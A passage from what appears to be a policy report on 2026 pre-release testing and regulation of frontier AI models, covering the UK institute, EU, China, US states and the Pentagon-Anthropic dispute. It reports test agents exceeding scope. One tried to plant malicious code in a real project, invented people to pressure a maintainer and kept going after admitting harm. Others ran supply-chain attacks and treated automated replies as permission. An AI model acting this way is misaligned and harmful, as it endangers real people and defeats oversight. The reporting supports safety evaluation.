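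Anthropic withheld the model, but the evidence that it did so because of the request is circumstantial. The company declined to comment on Politico's story. Its announcement is equally consistent with a request about British testers and with a broader understanding with Washington about all foreigners, since the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get Mythos 5.1 either. Under either explanation, Anthropic needed American goodwill before it could share the model with a foreign government.

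*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports a second refusal by Anthropic within the month. The other accounts name only Mythos 5.1, so Kelly may have counted the same refusal twice.

There is no similar evidence about OpenAI, which declined to comment to Bloomberg. The institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, the week the request became public. OpenAI therefore had no new Astra launch to show whether it was complying.

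### The British response

In public, the British government avoided criticising Washington. It said the institute still worked closely with the US government and both companies, and that "no country can tackle [the risks of AI] alone". De Zoete wrote in his letter that the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". Testers can follow the general trend without testing every minor version, but they can't know that a version is minor until somebody tests it. UK AISI's own results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview had differed noticeably.

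The news came at an awkward time, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week proposing Britain as an "honest broker" between countries and the institute as a leader in AI safety. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Less publicly, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the Americans. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's 11 October report that the US government reversed its position after his efforts. LBC calls the original measure a "ban", but everyone who described it first-hand called it a request. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which carries Reuters' summary, American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration.

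Only the Telegraph reported the story, and spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. It is unclear whether American agencies still expect to finish their own tests first. If the request explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, it was in effect for more than a month.

### Has access resumed?

OpenAI almost certainly gave the institute access to a model before release after the reversal. On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. OpenAI said that the testers had used a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The date they received it isn't public, but a model released in mid-November was probably not ready for outside testers until after the reversal.

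Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reported that Anthropic and UK AISI both published analyses of Mythos 5 on 23 October, so they were still working together. But the institute had been using Mythos 5 since July at the latest, so the analyses are not evidence that Anthropic has resumed sharing its newest models before release. Neither side has publicly confirmed that it has.

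### The August report: a test that reached real people

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that went wrong. To compare a new simulated network with an older one, the institute ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In each run, an AI agent had to complete a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off.

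On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour, but the problem had started on 25 July. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, though it concedes that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

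Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models had no cases in 44 runs combined. These rates need careful interpretation because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The institute's own mistakes contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. UK AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way with the correct prompt.

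In August the institute couldn't say whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. Its October analysis partly answers this. Researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model kept attacking as often as before. When researchers asked, it often agreed that continuing would cause harm, then continued. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", because the model's errors about what was real always favoured continuing the attack.

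In Anthropic's separate analysis, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. That rate is so high partly because the replays began when the agent was already well on its way to an attack. It is a poor measure of how often an agent would start an attack in ordinary use, where Anthropic's filters would also be on.

The August report is more credible than most accounts of AI testing because it embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic. It names the models, gives the number of runs and describes the testers' errors, so outsiders can decide how much weight to give the result. An American official worried about sharing models with Britain could also cite it, although OpenAI and Anthropic had let agents attack real organisations in their own tests.

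The institute was open about test results but slow to answer Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee of MPs had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when members were unavailable.

### The September report: would Astra do the same?

After July, the institute needed a way to look for this behaviour without endangering anyone, so for GPT-6 Astra it used language models to simulate the entire setting, including the internet and the people on it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the tests, which took place before the model's release with its cyber filters off. The prompt asked Astra only to complete a security evaluation.

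A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed one without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The testers then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

Astra often requested permission before attacking, which the two earlier models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

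The test's main weakness is that Astra may have detected the simulation. That might have made it behave better, as Apollo Research worried in its own tests, or attack more freely because nobody seemed real. The 29.2% rate also doesn't apply to the version for paying customers, which has filters designed to block such attacks. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful than the rate itself, since a newer and supposedly better-behaved model did worse under similar conditions.

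OpenAI had told customers the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software security company, points out that the launch announcement said Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI put the less flattering outside findings in the system card but left them out of the announcement. Both sets of results may be accurate, because the tests were different, but anyone who read only the announcement would have thought that OpenAI had solved the problem. The institute's full report came 25 days after the first customers got Astra, which was late for them but still much better than no report.

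Other agencies can also use published results. In December, UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had tried to secure, with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra breached it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the testers had again made a mistake, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. This time the models had no internet access.

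The NCSC used the result to advise British organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they can't be maintained. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. A company deciding whether to spend money on following this advice can read the evidence behind it, which it could not do if only classified American tests had covered the model.

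### Testing at another government's pleasure

Britain did nothing to cause the September request, and UK AISI had no enforceable agreement when Anthropic left it out. A country that relies on voluntary testing needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's home government. Britain is better placed than most because it has a well-funded institute, a close alliance with the United States, and a minister whom American officials would listen to. A smaller country might have waited much longer for access, or never had it in the first place.

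Merely delaying British tests can make them less useful. Suppose American agencies take the full 30 days that the June order allows, British testers start when the first partners do, and the public gets the model 13 days later, as with GPT-5.6. The British would have 13 days to test before release, instead of 43 if they had started alongside the Americans. If the partners get the model only a few days before the public, as OpenAI planned for Astra, most British testing would happen after release, too late for the developer to strengthen the safeguards beforehand.

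A British law requiring access could help, and the European Union already has legal powers to demand it. But a British law would not cancel an American export order. A developer subject to both would have to disobey one government or leave Britain, the smaller market, and it would probably leave.

Narayan argues that Britain should develop more of the technology itself. That would give it more say in the long run, but Google DeepMind, the obvious British candidate, belongs to an American company. A written agreement with Washington that let both countries start testing on the same day would be quicker and far cheaper. The Americans have some reason to sign, since UK AISI has more money than CAISI and keeps finding faults in models that Americans use. They could still withdraw, but they would have to do so openly, whereas in September Britain's loss of access became public through a leak.

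## Compulsory rules: the European Union, China and the US states

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a new model only if the developer agrees and, as events in September 2026 showed, the US government doesn't object. The European Union, China and some US states have laws that require developers to cooperate. Access laws make a developer give officials a model or confidential information about it, while disclosure laws make it publish information. The EU relies mainly on access laws and the US states mainly on disclosure laws. China requires companies to pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public.

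### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

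According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can request information, demand access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

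The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to a model's source code and weights, the computers that host it, and everything that the developer's own employees can use. This can go deeper than any access described in published accounts of American and British testing. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the testers did, which helps keep the test questions secret.

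If the Commission demanded a model's weights, an American developer might need a licence from the US Commerce Department to comply. Lawyers disagree about whether using a hosted model is an export, but sending a copy of the weights to Brussels clearly would be. The Commission could avoid this problem by testing the model on the developer's own computers.

### What developers send around a release

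OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the other developers concerned have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Each signatory agrees to write a framework describing how it assesses risks and which protections it will add as those risks grow. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

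The framework must also describe whether and by what process governments influence the developer's decisions to release models. If OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their frameworks up to date, the AI Office should have a written account of how the US government's requests affect their launches. Neither company has published more than a few sentences about this.

A second document, the Model Report, covers the risks of a single model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code, shows that the developer must submit the report by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer may submit it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and immediately receives a shorter interim report. National security laws can justify redactions, so American secrecy rules might keep the results of the NSA's classified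 test out of the AI Office's copy.

Suppose a developer releases a model in Europe on 2 November 2026. It must approve its framework by 19 October and send it to the AI Office by 26 October, but the full Model Report may not arrive until 23 November, three weeks after the release. The AI Office may therefore have read about the company's procedures before the launch without having seen a full account of the model.

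The public gets much less. A developer has to publish summaries of these documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

### Can the EU stop a model before release?

Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Officials learn about the most advanced models early, because a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is building one. However, the officials' power to test a model at that stage is doubtful. SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* presents the Act's testing power alongside its definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that the power does not cover an unreleased model.

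The implementing regulation of July 2026, by contrast, lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It could do so only if there were a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and preliminary evidence that the developer had broken the Act.

This is the closest thing the EU has to a veto, but a court could reject it on the grounds that a procedural regulation cannot extend the Act to models the Act excludes. The Commission's case would be strongest against a finished model with a launch date, which is hard to describe as a research prototype, and weakest against a model the developer was using only internally.

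A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Before its powers took effect, the Commission spent months asking for access to Claude Mythos Preview. Those powers are of limited use against a company that offers a model only to American organisations.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of very advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use.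 It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Officials had said in July that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The companies then voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which cites the Euronews story.

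The companies have a plausible defence, because the hacks happened during testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply to testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the reply in Italian). That rule would be sensible, but it is difficult to find in the Act's definition, which depends on whether a model is on the market, not where it does damage. The Commission has two better arguments. The Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out, and a model that was already on sale when the developer tested it is not a pre-market prototype.

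So far the Commission has asked questions, and it calls talks with developers its "first tool of choice". Hardwareluxx reported that officials in the investigation had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and there has been no public sign since then of a compulsory evaluation or a recall. The Commission may also lack the staff to do much more. According to an Agence Europe headline, 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

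Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies' warnings might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch. This would backfire as a rule for regulators. OpenAI published a frank warning about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, but the next such warning would be much vaguer if it could keep a developer out of the European market.

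### China: clearance before launch

China has the clearest system of compulsory clearance. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every general chatbot. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech.

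The company begins by testing its own service. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which listed 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breach of copyright. A company needed at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and at least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable. It also needed 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse every question that touched on politics. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

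The company sends its results to the CAC's local office, with details of its training data and its list of blocked keywords. Officials then question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of their questions concerned President Xi Jinping and other sensitive political subjects.

These tests mostly measure what a chatbot will say. The 2024 document listed dangers for developers to pay attention to, such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for them. A model exceptionally good at cyberattacks could presumably pass if its answers were politically acceptable. The CAC can block a launch, which CAISI and UK AISI cannot, but it may learn less about a model's dangerous abilities from its filing tests than they do from theirs.

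Little is known about delays and refusals. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed the first time without a clear reason, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second attempt after a process that took months. The same newspaper reported in June 2025 that an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features in China had stalled at the CAC because of the trade dispute with the United States. If that is right, officials were using a safety review as leverage in the dispute, and a foreign company had little hope of forcing a decision because the Measures set no deadline for one.

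The CAC publishes the names of services that pass. It counted 302 by the end of 2024, and another 105 applications had gone through a lighter local procedure because they used a model that was already on file. It does not publish a list of failures, so outsiders can't calculate its rejection rate. The test results aren't public either.

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that stays out of public use. They do not separately require clearance to publish weights. Moonshot AI needs to file the chatbot it runs for Chinese users, but people abroad can use the weights of Kimi K3 without a filing. Those users can also remove the behavior the CAC tested for. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

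### California, New York and Illinois

No American state reviews a model before release. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish information instead. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

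Such a company must publish a report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company can remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. In the EU, by contrast, officials get the full text and the public may get a summary.

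California's officials receive risk summaries and incident reports that the public does not. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services the summaries, which cover models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

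California's definition of an incident is narrow. Tampering with weights, stealing them or losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to California. The EU's code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

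New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, the only provision that resembled a right to block a release.

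Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which could catch a developer that publishes a good framework but does not follow it. California and New York do not require anyone outside the company to check this.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

A federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law pre-empting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

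The administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objection that neither the president nor the commission has this power. The objection looks strong, since an executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue but can't repeal a state's statute. No court has settled the matter. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any judge ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI.

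Political pressure has been more effective than legal arguments against state AI rules. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

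Congress has come closer to a compromise. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, almost exactly the areas that the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that the act would spare laws already in force.

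On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn this into a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. If Congress set a five-day deadline for incident reports, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive but California's 15-day deadline would not. The comparison would be harder if a state required fewer reports but better audits, because someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Trahan has not published the full text.

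Her version has better prospects than it did in the summer because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump could still veto it.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses (reported in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair complaint about AI laws in general, since his group counted 131 enacted by states in 2025, but a weak one about frontier laws. California's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York copied much of California's text, so a developer can use nearly the same documents for both states.

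### Informing officials or informing the public

Under an access law, officials can learn things that a developer would never publish. An official with the weights can test whether the safeguards hold, while a reader in California has to rely on the developer's summary. But if the AI Office reads an alarming Model Report and does nothing, the public will probably never find out. Researchers, customers and rival companies can check a published report for errors and complain about what they find without permission from an understaffed agency.

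Laws that require public disclosure and laws that require confidential reporting could make up for each other's weaknesses if officials were allowed to compare a developer's public account with its confidential one. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but California does not routinely get the unredacted assessment it would need to detect one. The EU's AI Office may have that assessment, but confidentiality rules limit what it can disclose. The office could help a lot by publishing one sentence about each major model, stating whether the developer's public account fairly reflects the confidential one.

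## Who holds the weights: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and open-weight models

The European Commission can now demand access to a model's weights. A copy of the weights gives more lasting access than an account on the developer's service, because a developer can shut off a model it hosts on its own computers. Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 for every customer within five hours of the government's written order in June 2026. If customers had been running their own copies, Anthropic could have stopped distributing new ones, but the existing copies would have kept working.

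Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, but still needs the developer for the next version. The Pentagon learned this in its dispute with Anthropic, which began in late 2025 and was still in court a year later.

### Do government testers ever get a copy?

No public document shows that American or British testers have received the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). The access that OpenAI and Anthropic have described would not have required a copy of them.

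The most likely exception is classified testing. The model would have to run inside the classified network, and developers already know how to do this. Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks, according to Harris and Cho. If the NSA tests covered models on a similar network, it probably holds a working copy of an unreleased model for up to 30 days. Officials have not confirmed this or said who deletes the copy afterwards.

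Testers have good reasons to want a copy of a model's weights. They could retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, study its inner workings as well as its answers, and do all this without the developer watching. But every extra copy is another place where a spy could steal the model.

### What the Pentagon had

Since March 2025, the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had used delivered copies of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. The best account of how this worked is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

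Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot access the model, change it, switch it off or see what users type. The model does not update itself, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone relies on it. One safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. It is unclear whether the Pentagon or its contractors could retrain the model.

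Anthropic's only remaining control was therefore its contract terms. Its usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, and would probably never have found out if an analyst had broken one.

### Two exceptions and an ultimatum

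In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful military operations. This is a reasonable position, and the obvious way to act on it was to buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover if the Pentagon decided to switch suppliers.

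Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the department needs it. Hegseth carried out the first threat, and there is no sign that he invoked the act.

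Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Hegseth nevertheless said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

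Compelling Anthropic to supply its existing model would have been much easier than compelling it to supply a new one. The department already had a working Claude, and the two bans were only written terms, so an order could in principle have set them aside. An order to train a future model that never refused a military task would have required skilled work from unwilling staff, and officials would have struggled to check the result.

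### Could Anthropic sabotage a model it had handed over?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the label. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. By late March Michael had stopped making the claim. The government argued instead that a hostile developer could train a hidden flaw into the next version.

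That second worry is more serious. Nobody can fully inspect a model by examining its weights, and testers catch only the behaviour they manage to provoke. OpenAI conceded in September that it would probably not reliably detect GPT-6 Astra secretly underperforming on tests. But the worry applies to every developer, and the government accepted in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company, partly over what Anthropic had told the press.

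Michael's conduct also makes it hard to believe he feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. She provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the statute is aimed at covert acts, not at an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.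 She ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, but she left the department free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter a model after delivery. The majority also relied on the possibility of updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

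The appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the rulings are legally compatible, but they conflict on why the government acted. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court's majority thought the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy.

The majority is right that training shapes which requests a model refuses, and that a delivered copy keeps that training. But the two supporting examples described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) are weak. In the first, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency. This seems to be an episode in Lin's order, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem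 once it knew. In the second, Anthropic claimed a potential military operation would violate its terms. Lin describes what may be the same incident, but records that Amodei told the department Anthropic had no objection.

The ruling could also reach well beyond Anthropic, since commercial models generally refuse some requests. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written for contractors, gives a similar warning about domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

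The best argument for the majority is that judges are badly placed to manage military supplies during a war. The same court relied on it in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference in how the department obtained vital technology during an active conflict. This is a strong reason to let the department stop using Claude, but a weaker one to let it label the company a security risk, because the department could have changed suppliers without the label. The department replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin noted that this problem did not appear in Michael's memo.

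### The position in late November

The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

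For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction stops it from enforcing the wider boycott. Mondaq advises that a contractor needs to remove Claude only if a department contracting officer says so in writing.

In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves room for other uses. Freedom Bunker's blog post *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes him, also relays a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The delivered copies kept working, whereas a supplier could have cut off a hosted model on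 the day the talks failed. Anthropic had in any case offered an orderly handover.

The label has probably hurt Anthropic less than the company feared. Harris and Cho report that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, while its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. But Lin's first injunction limited the damage from late March, so these figures don't show what the full boycott would have done.

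The dispute also matters for pre-release testing because it shows how little a developer can see after handing over a copy of its model. If the NSA tested a copy on its own network and then used it to break into a foreign computer, the developer would probably not know. If the developer hosts the model itself, it at least has logs, unless it agrees to switch them off. Developers therefore have good reason to insist on supervised access.

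### The export rule for weights

The Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025, days before the administration left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more calculations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. It also limited exports of AI chips, and those limits drew most of the complaints.

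The rule exempted published weights, since a licence is pointless for a file anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open-weight model could therefore have exempted more closed models.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

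Even if it had been in force, the rule would not have delayed a release. A developer could have launched a model and let foreigners use it over the internet, as long as it did not export the weights. By contrast, the export order of June 2026 cut off use of two hosted models whose weights had not been exported.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models on cyber tasks.

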